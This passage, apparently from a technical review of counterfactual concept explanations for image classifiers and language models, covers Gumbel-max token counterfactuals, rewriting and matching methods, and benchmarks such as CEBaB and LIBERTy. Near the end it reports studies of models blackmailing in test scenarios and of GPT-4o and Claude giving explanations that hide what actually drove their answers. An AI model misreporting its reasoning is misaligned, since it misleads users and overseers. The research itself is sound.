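Bjøru and colleagues also averaged these probabilities over groups of CelebA photos. Among people the classifier labelled "young", making the hair grey changed the label for 31.8%, adding glasses changed it for 0.2%, and making the person old changed it for 97.2%.

For their second classifier, which judges attractiveness, the results differed from TCAV's. Among women without arched eyebrows whom the classifier labelled "not attractive", TCAV gave "arched eyebrows" a score of 0.995, meaning that moving the activations slightly along the concept's vector raised the "attractive" score for almost all of them. The researchers calculated the effect of the edits only for young people. Adding arched eyebrows to photos of young women with the same label changed it for only 3.4%. The gap is partly because the second figure leaves out older women and a rise in the score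 may be too small to change the label. For men, the direction of the effect also differed. TCAV gave the concept a score of 0.977, but among young men, removing arched eyebrows changed the label to "attractive" for 21.4% of those who had them, while adding them did so for 0.3% of the rest. The researchers suggest that TCAV's vector also includes concepts that tend to occur with arched eyebrows.

The edits may have side effects. Giving young women a five o'clock shadow made 13.9% of them "attractive". The researchers report no figure for removing one from a woman, presumably because no woman in the group had one. The generator had probably seen few women with a five o'clock shadow, so it is hard to know what else the edit changed.

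### What can go wrong?

In theory, the residual detail should be independent of the concepts. Bjøru and colleagues' implementation, however, uses the whole original photo as the residual detail and gives it to the generator, StarGAN, together with the new concepts. The photo still shows the old concepts, so the method relies on StarGAN to replace them completely.

The woman's result depends heavily on this step because one image, which shows her as an old woman without grey hair or glasses, accounts for 87.9% of the probability. The researchers treat its "young" label as the classifier's mistake, but StarGAN may not have made her look old enough. If the classifier had labelled that image "old", p would have been 1 instead of 0.121.

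Some generators do infer the residual detail separately. *Diffusion Causal Models for Counterfactual Estimation* (Sanchez and Tsaftaris, 2022) runs a diffusion model without randomness to convert an image into noise, which serves as the background variable, then converts the noise back into an image while steering towards the concept's new value. It tests this with only two variables, the concept and the image. *Positional Segmentor-Guided Counterfactual Fine-Tuning for Spatially Localized Image Synthesis* (2026) describes deep structural causal models in which an encoder infers the image's noise, and inverting the attributes' equations recovers the attributes' noise. *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026) applies the same three steps to chest X-rays, with age, sex and race as causes of the image. Such methods avoid passing the whole original photo to the generator, but Hwang and colleagues' theorem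 implies that we cannot tell from the training data alone whether the resulting image is the one that would have existed.

The generator can also share the classifier's biases, because Bjøru and colleagues trained both on the same photos. If StarGAN changes an unnamed property along with a named one, the classifier may also have learned to associate the two. The explanation could then attribute the unnamed property's effect to the named one.

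Mistakes in the causal graph are just as hard to notice. The researchers relied on a language model for some of the arrows, and they made age and gender independent despite a correlation in the data because they considered it spurious. The range for the partially specified model covers any equations that fit the graph, but it depends on the arrows being right and the concepts having no hidden common causes. If age did not affect hair or glasses, the correct answer for the woman would be 0, outside the range of 0.121 to 0.138.

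Finally, the classifier may use properties that the vocabulary doesn't name. CelebA has labels for 40 attributes, and the researchers selected those that correlated most with age or attractiveness. This criterion is associational, so it can miss a property that the classifier uses but is only weakly correlated with the target.

Making people old changed the label for 97.2% of them when hair and glasses could also change, and for 96.6% when those stayed fixed. Almost all of the effect must therefore come from other signs of age that the generator adds but the vocabulary leaves out, such as wrinkles and bags under the eyes. Bjøru and colleagues argue for reporting total effects because these do not depend on how many such features are in the vocabulary, whereas the direct effect of age would shrink to zero if it included them all. But the total effect of age reveals little about what an age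 classifier responds to.

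## How are counterfactual concept explanations built for language models?

A language model can classify a text or generate one. To explain a classification, a researcher needs a version of the text in which one concept is different, just as the image methods used an altered version of the photo. Explaining generated text is harder because the model picks its words partly at random, so if a researcher changes the model and runs it again, some of the differences between the old and new texts will be due to chance.

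### Changing a concept in a text

*Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (Gat, Calderon and colleagues, 2023) proposed two ways to get a counterfactual version of a text. One is to have a second language model rewrite the text, and the other is to search for a similar text that a person wrote. Suppose a classifier scores job applications and receives this short CV: "I am 30. I left school at 18 and have worked in accounts for 12 years. I restore old bicycles."

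What would the score have been if the applicant had a degree? Age is a confounder, because it affects both how likely people are to have a degree and how much experience their CVs show. Experience is a mediator, because three years at university would have delayed her first job. To rewrite the CV, the researcher takes four steps:

1. Use a causal graph to sort the other concepts into confounders and mediators.
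2. Prompt a language model to give the applicant a degree and keep the confounders fixed, so that she is still 30.
3. Add that the mediators may change as a result. (For the direct effect, tell the model to keep her experience fixed too.)
4. Run the classifier on both versions and subtract the original score from the new one.

A good rewrite would be "I am 30. I have a degree in accounting and have worked in accounts for nine years. I restore old bicycles."

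Matching uses another person's CV instead:

1. Collect CVs from people who have degrees.
2. Pick the one most similar to the original, making sure that the confounders agree.
3. Run the classifier on both CVs and subtract.

The best match might be "I am 30. I studied history and have worked in accounts for eight years. I play hockey." Suppose the classifier adds 0.02 for every year of experience, 0.3 for a degree and 0.1 for a team sport.

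| CV | Years of work | Score | Estimated effect of a degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 | 0.24 | |
| Rewrite, experience free to change | 9 | 0.48 | +0.24 |
| Rewrite, experience unchanged | 12 | 0.54 | +0.30 |
| Match | 8 | 0.56 | +0.32 |

If the applicant would have started work exactly three years later, +0.24 is correct. But a language model may add the degree and leave the rest of the CV unchanged, and a reader could not tell from the scores that the result was the direct effect. Even nine years is a guess based on typical graduates, since nobody can tell from the CV whether this applicant would have studied part-time or chosen another career.

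*A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) relies even more on the language model. Given a record and a change to a sensitive attribute, the model infers which other features would change, without being given any causal rules. The paper measures unfairness as the average absolute change in the classifier's predicted probability. Using absolute values prevents effects in opposite directions from cancelling, but errors in the rewritten records can make a fair classifier look unfair.

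Another difficulty is that many different sentences could give the applicant a degree. *Compared to What?* (2026) argues that this makes adding a degree an ill-defined change, and proposes checking whether the measured effect is larger than the effect of rewording that keeps the meaning. If changing "old bicycles" to "vintage bikes" moved the score by 0.05, a shift of 0.04 after adding a degree would be little evidence that the degree mattered.

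Matching avoids artificial text but compares two different people. In the table, hockey accounts for 0.10 of the estimated effect. Averaging over several matches reduces the influence of such chance differences, and Gat and colleagues found that averaging over ten matches or rewrites improved every method they tried. But the average estimates an interventional effect for people like the applicant, not the counterfactual effect for her. Searching for similar texts can also unintentionally hold a mediator fixed, because it favours graduates with about 12 years of experience.

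To make the search respect the causal graph, Gat and colleagues train a network to judge similarity. A language model writes some of the training examples but isn't needed afterwards, which makes matching up to 1,000 times faster than rewriting. The training teaches the network to rank candidates in this order:

1. Rewrites in which only the intended concept has changed.
2. Real texts with the same confounder values.
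3. Rewrites in which the wrong concept has changed.
4. Real texts with different confounder values.

They also prove that explanations based on approximate counterfactuals rank concepts in the order of their true average effects, whereas a hidden confounder can mislead any method that uses only observed data. The proof equates the classifier's expected output on the approximate counterfactuals with its expected output under the intervention. That equality would not hold if the language model always left the experience at 12 years.

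Rewriting did better than matching on restaurant reviews that people had edited by hand, but matching did better in *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026), which produced both versions of each text from a known causal model.

### Keeping chance fixed when a model writes

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a token is proportional to e raised to its logit, and a program called a sampler draws the next token at random according to these probabilities.

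Steering a model with a concept vector and then sampling new text shows what kinds of text the steered model writes, which is an interventional result. A counterfactual shows how one particular text would have read if the steered model had written it with the same random draws. Toker and colleagues switched off random sampling in their own data because they could not otherwise keep the random draws the same between the two versions of a text.

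Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, keep the sampling but separate the chance from the rest of the computation. They use a known result called the Gumbel-max trick:

next token = the token v with the largest value of logit(v) + noise(v)

Each noise value is an independent draw from the Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a value below x is exp(−exp(−x)). This rule picks every token with exactly the probability that the model gives it. All the randomness is now in the noise, so the noise can serve as the background variable in the three steps of a counterfactual:

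1. For each position in the text, draw noise values that would have made the original model choose the token that is there.
2. Change the model.
3. Generate the text again with the same noise. If the new text is longer than the old one, draw fresh noise for the extra positions.

In an invented example, a model that can choose from only three tokens completes "Alex works as a" with "doctor". A researcher then steers the model towards text about women.

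| | nurse | doctor | teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Original logit | −0.69 | −1.20 | −1.61 |
| Inferred noise | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.20 |
| Original total | 0.31 | 0.80 | −0.41 |
| Probability after steering | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Logit after steering | −0.36 | −2.30 | −1.61 |
| New total with the same noise | 0.64 | −0.30 | −0.41 |

To infer the noise, the algorithm starts with the total for "doctor", which has to be the largest. It draws this total from a Gumbel distribution shifted by the logarithm of the sum of e^logit over all tokens. Here the shift is zero, and the draw is 0.80. It then draws the other two totals from Gumbel distributions shifted by their own logits and cut off above 0.80. Subtracting each token's logit from its total gives that token's noise.

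With this noise, the steered model writes "nurse". Other noise values would also fit the original text. If the noise for "doctor" had been 3.00, its new total would have been 0.70 and the word would have stayed. Over many draws, "doctor" stays in one case out of three, compared with one in ten if the researcher samples again from the steered model.

### Side effects of changing a model

If nobody changes the model, regenerating with the inferred noise returns exactly the original text. Any difference after a change is therefore an effect of the change, given this model of the noise. Ravfogel and colleagues used this to look for side effects in two language models, GPT2-XL and Llama 3 8B. They took the first five words of 500 Wikipedia sentences, had the original model continue each one for up to 25 tokens, and regenerated the continuations after a change of one of these kinds:

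- **Knowledge editing.** A method called MEMIT adjusts some of the weights so that the model places the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris, or koalas in New Zealand instead of Australia.
- **Steering.** One version aims to make the model more truthful, and another shifts its activations from those typical of men's biographies to those typical of women's.
- **Instruction tuning.** Further training teaches the model to follow instructions.

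Few of these sentences had anything to do with the intended changes, so an ideal intervention would have left nearly all of them unchanged. Edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one version into the other, scaled by length. It was 10–15% after the knowledge edits and larger after the other changes. Of the five randomly chosen continuations printed in the paper for each changed model, each knowledge edit left four unchanged, while steering and instruction tuning changed all five.

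Some of the changes had little to do with the target concept. GPT2-XL changed a person's job from education researcher to microbiologist after gender steering, and a species' location from Mexico to Switzerland after the koala edit. The result for truthfulness is harder to interpret because the steered model was a version of the instruction-tuned Llama 3, while the original sentences appear to come from the base model. Instruction tuning may therefore have caused some of the differences.

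A large edit distance doesn't imply many separate side effects, because once one token changes, the model computes every later token from a different context. The noise is also fixed by position. If the new text has an extra token early on, the model generates every later word using noise that the algorithm inferred for a different word, so the two texts may diverge even where the change has little influence.

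Ravfogel and colleagues also regenerated 75 sentences that placed the Louvre in Paris. After the edit, 54.6% mentioned Rome and the rest still mentioned Paris. Other details also changed, and in one case the Louvre's founder went from Bernard le Gendre to Pope Hadrian. The researchers attribute such changes to side effects or to spurious associations in the model. Some could also be reasonable consequences of the edit, since a museum in Rome would presumably have had a different founder. Whether such a change counts as an error depends on what should stay fixed, as with total and direct effects.

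### Other models of the noise

The Gumbel-max trick is only one way to draw tokens with the right probabilities. Another is inverse transform sampling, which places the tokens in some order along the line from 0 to 1 and gives each a segment whose length equals its probability. It then draws a random point on the line and picks the token whose segment contains it. To compute a counterfactual, the researcher keeps the same point and changes the segments to match the new probabilities.

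In the example, the original token was "doctor". The table gives the probability of each token after steering:

| Method | nurse | doctor | teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling again with new noise | 70% | 10% | 20% |
| Same Gumbel noise | 56% | 33% | 11% |
| Same point, order nurse–doctor–teacher | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| Same point, order nurse–teacher–doctor | 0% | 33% | 67% |

The last three methods all match the probabilities of both the original and the steered model, so no amount of generated text could show which is right. The coin models in the first section had the same problem. Here, just reordering the vocabulary changes the counterfactual from "nurse" to "teacher" in two-thirds of cases.

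Ravfogel and colleagues reject inverse transform sampling partly because it is sensitive to this arbitrary order, and partly because the Gumbel method guarantees counterfactual stability. Under this guarantee, one token can replace another only if the change to the model raised the new token's probability relative to the old one's. For example, steering raised the probability of "nurse" by the largest factor, so a text that already had "nurse" would keep it. But other noise models also guarantee counterfactual stability.

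The researchers' strongest argument for Gumbel noise comes from Louis Thurstone's 1927 theory of choice. The theory gives each option a fixed value plus independent noise from the same distribution, and the option with the largest total is chosen. With more than two options, only Gumbel noise produces a language model's probabilities under this theory. The argument works only if one accepts Thurstone's theory, which the researchers describe as mainly an appeal to precedent, and they acknowledge that other choices are possible.

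Thurstone's theory seems a weak guide to how a language model's sampler works, because the sampler is a program that somebody wrote. If the sampler uses the Gumbel-max trick and someone records the noise, the counterfactual is a fact about that program. If the text comes from another sampler or from a person, the counterfactual describes an assumed process.

### Changing a word and replaying the noise

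Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, build the Gumbel-max trick into the sampler from the start. They keep the model fixed, change part of the text, and ask how the rest would have continued. Because they store the state of the random number generator at each position, they can reproduce the original noise exactly instead of inferring it. Reusing a single random seed would not be enough, because the edited text becomes part of the model's input, so generation would start at a later position and use the wrong noise.

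In one example, Llama 3 8B wrote a story about Captain Lyra, who finds a treasure island and loses everything. The researchers renamed her Maeve in the first sentence and had the model regenerate the rest. With new noise, the story changed after a few words. When the model reused the original noise, the next sentence stayed the same, but the plot later diverged and Maeve reunited with a lost love. The name therefore influenced the plot, although nothing in the story seems to depend on it.

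They also replaced single tokens in answers to 2,000 questions. On both models they tested, text regenerated with the old noise was closer to the original than text regenerated with new noise. In a test on Llama, inverse transform sampling also kept the texts closer than new noise did, but less so than the Gumbel method.

Chatzi and colleagues used the method to look for bias. They had Llama generate census records for 114 fictional people, then changed each person's sex and regenerated the text that followed. Most men's incomes stayed the same or fell when their sex was changed to female, and most women's stayed the same or rose when theirs was changed to male. The original records did not show this, since the median income was the same for both sexes.

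These are effects within the model's writing, and the order of writing matters. Each record gave income before education, so education could not mediate the effect of sex on income, though it may in the real world. If the prompt had asked for education first, the total effect might have been different.

Handwritten edits to a model's reasoning may also make a thought look less influential than it is. *Thought Branches* (2025) studied the written reasoning of models in scenarios where they could blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. Sentences that people wrote into the reasoning had little effect on what the models did, and the models often ignored or quickly overrode them. Replacing a sentence with one that the model generated itself changed its plans more often.

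### Does keeping the noise preserve the meaning?

Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) object in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* that keeping the noise for each token ignores what the token means. In their example, a model playing a text adventure sees a bear and chooses option 2, which is to hide. The counterfactual replaces the bear with a lion in the jungle, and option 2 is now to face the lion. The Gumbel method makes "2" more likely because the model chose "2" before, even though that choice was cautious in the first scene and is reckless in the second.

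Their alternative is to keep an abstraction of the action fixed, such as whether it is cautious or brave:

1. Infer the background variable of the abstraction from the original scene and the fact that the action was cautious.
2. Use it to compute how likely a cautious action is in the new scene.
3. Divide that probability among the cautious actions in proportion to how likely the model is to choose each one, and do the same for the brave actions.

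Suppose the model normally chooses options 1, 2 and 3 in the lion scene with probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and only option 2 is brave. If the second step gives a 90% chance of caution, option 1 gets 0.9 × 0.3/0.5 = 0.54, option 3 gets 0.36 and option 2 gets the remaining 0.10. The method needs only samples from the model, not its logits, but drawing enough samples can take a lot of compute.

Pona and colleagues repeated the gender steering of GPT2-XL on 250 biographies. The most likely profession changed in 40% of cases with token-level noise and in 4% with profession as the abstraction. When a language model found the categories instead, the figures for its categories were 38% and 12%.

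The lower figures are better only if the profession was supposed to stay the same. Someone rewriting a biography with a different gender would probably want that. But someone testing gender steering for side effects needs to know whether it changes people's professions, and a method designed to preserve professions will hide those changes. The abstraction also still requires assumptions about noise, because the researcher has to say how the background variable behind "cautious" carries over from bears to lions.

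### Replaying noise from human writing

McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026), in *Gumbel Machine*, put the inferred noise to practical use. They want to show students an improved version of their own work that still resembles the original. A language model stands in for the student, and the algorithm infers the noise that would have made it write the student's text. It then receives a request for a higher or lower score on one criterion and writes a new version, choosing the token with the largest value of

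logit + β × noise

A larger β keeps the new version closer to the original. A structural counterfactual requires the noise to stay fixed, but the main experiments set β to 0.1 or 0.05, which shrank the noise. This has the same effect as making the sampler less random.

Before any extra training, replaying the noise raised the similarity between new versions of school students' summaries and the originals from 0.31 to 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. The new versions still rarely earned the requested scores. After the researchers trained the model on student writing and on which texts deserved which scores, the results matched the requested scores much better, but similarity fell to 0.39. Four teachers compared these versions with ones from a model that was only told to make minimal edits. When they rated one version as closer to the student's text, they chose the replayed one 62% of the time.

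McNichols and colleagues describe their results as counterfactuals about the stand-in model, not about how the student would have written, for two reasons. Before training, the model gave student writing a low probability, so the inferred noise mostly reflected how poorly the model fitted the text. Students also plan and revise, while the model writes from left to right.

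## How can we tell whether a counterfactual concept explanation is right?

Suppose that, according to an explanation, a job applicant's score would have been 0.24 higher if she had a degree. To check this, we would need the CV she would have written in that case, which does not exist. Researchers can instead ask people to write the missing text, generate it from a causal model they designed themselves, or check for properties that every correct counterfactual must have. When a language model explains its own answer, they can also edit the prompt and run the model again.

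### Reviews rewritten by people

In 2022, Abraham and colleagues built the CEBaB benchmark from 2,299 restaurant reviews on the booking site OpenTable. They paid people to rewrite each review as if the food, service, ambiance or noise had been better or worse, or had gone unmentioned. The originals and edits together came to 15,089 texts. Five people then labelled each text, and for 99% of the edits a majority agreed that the edited aspect had the intended value.

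Running a classifier on both versions of a review gives an estimate of the ICaCE, the effect of the change in that single case. The benchmark scores an explanation method by how far its estimate is from this one. The effect on the classifier can differ from the effect on readers. Changing the service from bad to good raised readers' ratings by 0.98 stars on average, but raised the prediction of BERT, a widely used language model, by 1.42.

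Abraham and colleagues compared six methods with a simple baseline. To estimate the effect of worse food on a review, the baseline randomly picks a real review that has bad food but matches the original on all other aspects, then takes the difference between the model's outputs for the two reviews. Only two of the six methods matched the baseline on any measure. However, TCAV and CausaLM were at a disadvantage because they received no information about the new value of the concept, so they could not give different estimates for better food and worse food.

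The rewritten reviews are also guesses, since the people who wrote them had not eaten the meals. They made small edits to someone else's text, as a language model does when asked to change one concept. Gat and colleagues found that rewriting by ChatGPT had an average error of 0.32 on CEBaB, compared with 0.52 for their best matching method and 0.66 for a randomly chosen review with the right value for the changed concept. The lowest error, 0.28, came from T5, a much smaller model that they had trained on people's edits. This suggests that a method can lower its error on CEBaB partly by imitating human editors.

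### Texts from a known causal model

Toker and colleagues avoid human guesses in LIBERTy by writing the causal model themselves. It has three datasets. In the first, a model reads an interview with a nurse and predicts whether she has experienced workplace violence. In the second, it reads a post on a medical forum and chooses between migraine, sinusitis and influenza. In the third, it rates a job applicant's personal statement on a three-point scale. Each dataset has seven or eight concepts besides the label, and an equation for each concept. For example, a nurse's department is

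department = round(0.5 × gender + 0.4 × race + 0.4 + noise)

Here gender is 1 for men and 0 for women, race is 0 for African Americans, and departments 1 and 2 are intensive care and psychiatry. If the noise is 0.7, an African American man gets 1.6, which rounds to 2, psychiatry. With the same noise, a woman gets 1.1, which rounds to 1, intensive care. One of the published pairs of interviews shows this change.

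The texts come from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024:

1. Draw the noise and compute the concepts.
2. Draw a persona, which is a few facts about the writer, and a template, which sets the structure of the text. Many templates come from real forum posts and personal statements.
3. Have GPT-4o write the text from the concepts, persona and template, with random sampling switched off.
4. Change one concept, recompute the concepts that depend on it with the same noise, and have GPT-4o write a new text with the same persona and template.

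The persona and template are the background variables for the writing. Without them, GPT-4o would produce only one text for each combination of concepts.

Toker and colleagues used these pairs to test eight explanation methods on five models. They trained DeBERTa, T5 and a small version of Qwen 2.5 on the task, and only prompted Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o. The methods were rewriting, five kinds of matching, erasure with LEACE, and ConceptSHAP, which divides credit for a model's performance among concept vectors.

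### Scoring an explanation

LIBERTy has two scores. Error distance measures how far the estimated effect is from the true one. Order-faithfulness measures whether the explanation ranks two changes correctly, an idea that comes from Gat and colleagues. Suppose a model gives each applicant a probability of being weak, good or outstanding, and we want to score an invented explanation of two changes:

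| Change | Effect | Weak | Good | Outstanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a degree | True | −0.4 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| Add a degree | Estimated | −0.2 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Add volunteering | True | −0.1 | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| Add volunteering | Estimated | −0.1 | −0.1 | +0.2 |

Error distance is the average of three numbers. For the degree, they are:

- **Cosine distance**, which compares only the directions of the two effects: 1 − 0.12/(0.51 × 0.245) = 0.04.
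- **Euclidean distance** between them: √(0.2² + 0² + 0.2²) = 0.28.
- **Difference in length**: 0.51 − 0.245 = 0.265.

The error distance is therefore about 0.20, where 0 would be perfect.

To measure order-faithfulness, we subtract the effect of volunteering from the effect of the degree. The true differences are −0.3, +0.1 and +0.2, and the estimated ones are −0.1, +0.2 and −0.1. Two of the three signs agree, so the score is 0.67 out of a possible 1.

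If there are no ties, a random ranking would score 0.5 on average. Reversing a ranking turns every agreement into a disagreement and vice versa, so the scores of a ranking and its reverse average 0.5, and a random ranking is equally likely to be either.

| Method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, using a model trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on the probabilities of all concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
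| Matching on the most likely concept values | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching on sentence similarity | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching, using a model not trained on the task | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Rewriting | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erasure (LEACE) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The erasure scores cover only the medical posts and the three trained models. On the same posts and models, rewriting averages 0.59 and 0.47, and the best matching method averages 0.29 and 0.79. Erasure and rewriting are therefore closer than they appear in the table.

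Ties may explain some of the lowest scores. For Llama on the medical posts, rewriting had an order-faithfulness of 0.10. Without ties, reversing its rankings would make them 90% correct, which is hard to believe. More likely, many rewrites left Llama's output unchanged, so the estimated difference between two changes was zero and matched neither a positive nor a negative sign.

ConceptSHAP gives only an overall ranking of concepts, so Toker and colleagues scored it separately. It put 33% to 45% of the pairs of concepts in the right order, depending on the dataset, compared with 78% to 88% for the best of the matching methods. Each model had only 21 or 28 pairs, so ConceptSHAP may be no worse than chance.

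### Why does rewriting lose its lead?

Toker and colleagues think rewriting does well on CEBaB because language models and people edit short reviews in much the same way. In LIBERTy, however, the reference text follows the causal model's equations. If changing a nurse from male to female also moves the nurse to intensive care under those equations, a rewriter has no way to predict the move. Matching has an advantage because its candidate texts come from the same equations, so the women in them work in the departments that the model assigns to women.

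The rewriting prompt made some difference. Toker and colleagues say the best prompt was the one that named the confounders and mediators, and they used it throughout. But in their table for job applications and the three trained models, a prompt that listed all the concepts and allowed related ones to change scored better, with 0.54 and 0.58 compared with 0.57 and 0.54 for the prompt they used. The best matching method averages 0.28 and 0.79 in the same setting, so a better prompt would not have closed the gap.

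The test also somewhat favored the winning method, which judges similarity with a DeBERTa model trained to predict the label, because one of the explained models is another DeBERTa trained to do the same. The method's error was 0.16 for that model and 0.48 for GPT-4o. When GPT-4o rated job applications, rewriting had the smallest error of all the methods, 0.43, though it ranked changes less accurately than matching. Rewriting may have had the smallest error because GPT-4o responded weakly to most concepts in these texts. A rewrite that changes little will then be nearly right, whereas matching also picks up other differences between the two applicants.

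An obvious objection is that GPT-4o, rather than people, wrote these texts. Thirteen annotators found them fluent and rated the counterfactuals 4.44 out of 5 for plausibility, but they could find or infer only 84.7% of the concept values in the job applications. GPT-4o may also change incidental details. In the published pair of interviews, the male nurse is called James and the female nurse has no name. By definition, any such change counts as part of the effect of gender.

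Toker and colleagues reply that the benchmark tests whether a method finds what drives a model's output on these texts, which does not require realistic equations. This is a good defence of the reference effects but a weaker one of the ranking of methods, because matching requires texts produced in the same way as the one under study, and an auditor may not have them.

The age of the models matters less for the reference effects, which are exact for whatever model is under study. But the rewriter, Gemini 1.5 Pro, is also from 2024, and newer models might make better use of the causal graph or of example texts. Even a perfect writer could not infer the equations from a single CV, so a useful test would give a current model the same 500 texts that the matching methods use.

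### Tests for edited images

Explanations of image classifiers usually have to pass three simpler tests. The edited image must get the requested label (validity), resemble the original (closeness) and look like a real image (plausibility). Adversarial examples can be valid and close, and a realistic photo of another person can be valid and plausible. Even an image that passes all three may be only a contrastive explanation, since none of the tests involves a causal model.

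In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) call a change weakly valid if it changes the label of the input being explained, and strongly valid if every input with the new values gets a label other than the original one. They prove that no method can always find a strongly valid change. Model B from the first section shows why. It outputs "yes" if there is either a duck or a hidden coin showing 1, but not both. For a photo with a duck and a coin showing 0, removing the duck changes the answer to "no". But some other photos without ducks get "yes" because their coin shows 1, so the change is only weakly valid, and no other change is strongly valid.

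Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*, derive tests from properties that hold in every structural causal model:

- **Composition.** Setting a concept to the value it already has should return the original image.
- **Effectiveness.** After an edit, the concept should have its new value. A second classifier usually judges this.
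- **Reversibility.** Changing a concept and then changing it back should return the original image. This applies only if each image could have come from just one setting of the background variables.

The table shows results from running the tests on coloured handwritten digits and changing which digit appears. Lower values are better for the two errors.

| Editor | Composition error | Correct digit after edit | Reversibility error |
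|---|---|---|---|
| Always returns the original | 0.00 | 10.5% | 0.00 |
| Ignores the original and draws a new image | 19.04 | 97.1% | 19.04 |
| Variational autoencoder | 5.98 | 98.7% | 7.67 |
| Generative adversarial network | 4.92 | 94.3% | 9.22 |

An editor that does nothing gets perfect scores on two of the three tests. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) concludes from this that the scores cannot show which model is best unless one model wins on all three. Even among editors that do change the image, improving one score can worsen another. Monteiro and colleagues tested a face-editing model that kept either all 42 levels of detail from the original photo or only 8. Keeping only 8 made it easier to add or remove a smile, which raised the effectiveness score from 0.85 to 0.93, but it also raised the composition error from 3.7 to 20.9.

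Repeating a test can reveal more than running it once. After ten edits that should have changed nothing, the autoencoder's composition error was 17.36, almost as high as for an editor that ignores the original image. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) suggests also checking whether changing several concepts one at a time gives the same image as changing them all at once.

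The effectiveness test is only as reliable as the classifier used to score the edits. If the classifier has learned to recognise ducks by the water around them, an editor that adds water but no duck will pass the test. When Monteiro and colleagues trained the classifiers on digits whose colour depended on the digit, the classifiers' accuracy fell from 99.2% to 90.7%, but the ranking of the editors barely changed.

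The three tests can also miss wrong edits, even with a perfect judge. Suppose an editor flips the photo left to right whenever it removes a smile, and flips it back whenever it restores the smile. It passes composition, effectiveness and reversibility perfectly, but nobody would expect a person's hair parting to switch sides when they stop smiling. The three properties hold in every causal model, so passing the tests does not establish which one is right.

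### Do language models explain their own answers correctly?

A language model can simply tell a user why it gave an answer. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton and colleagues tested such explanations by measuring the concepts' effects:

1. Have a second language model list the concepts in a question, then remove each one or change its value.
2. Collect 50 answers to each version, and measure how much the probabilities of the answers change.
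3. Count how often the model's explanations imply that the concept mattered.
4. Compute the correlation between the measured effects and these rates. A score of 1 means that they match perfectly.

They used 30 questions designed to reveal social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams. The ranges in brackets are 90% credible intervals.

| Model | Social bias | Medical |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
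| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The intervals are too wide to say which model was most faithful, but individual questions show clear failures. In one, a rich man and a low-income man help at a bake sale, and the model is asked who is incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answered that it could not be determined. Its explanations always cited what the men were doing, which had an effect of 0.03, and never their wealth, which had an effect of 0.64. When the researchers removed the men's wealth from the question, GPT-4o often picked the man who had asked for help. Matton and colleagues infer that safety training had made the model cautious about questions that mention social groups, and that its explanations hid this.

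In a medical question, a patient's mental state on arrival had the largest effect (0.32) on Claude's answer. The explanations never mentioned it but always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

These tests change one concept at a time, which can make a correct explanation look unfaithful. If either of two concepts is enough for an answer, as with the smile and the high cheekbones earlier, both measured effects are zero, even though an explanation that cites both concepts would be correct. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* and add that artificial edits can produce medically inconsistent patients.

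### Do the explanations help anyone predict the model?

Mayne and colleagues propose a different test. If an explanation is faithful, it should help an observer predict what the model will do with a similar input. They took pairs of real cases, such as two heart patients, that differed in at most two features. Five other language models predicted the answer to the second case, with and without the explanation of the first. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

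gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, raising accuracy from 70% to 76% is a gain of 0.06/0.30 = 20%. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than those written by another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack.

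However, all five predictors were wrong for 5% to 15% of explanations. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

Prediction is a useful test, but a false explanation can pass it on real cases. If someone said that the duck classifier detects ducks, pairs of real photos would seldom expose the mistake, but an edit that removes only the duck would expose it at once. Editing single concepts and comparing real cases catch different errors, so a careful evaluation would use both.

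People seem to benefit as well. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), explanations made human participants better at predicting a model's answers to altered questions. Without an explanation, they tended to assume the model would repeat its original answer. The size of the benefit depended on how the researchers altered the questions. The explanations also made participants more confident, which would be harmful when an explanation is misleading.

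*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) used prediction to test tools that read a model's activations. First, an AI agent looked for odd behaviour in ordinary use and edited prompts to find its cause. For example, Google's Gemma 3 27B misread a line of code in 26 of 30 attempts, claiming that a function returned numbers from 2 to 9 when the true range was 2 to 11. After the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error once in 30 attempts.

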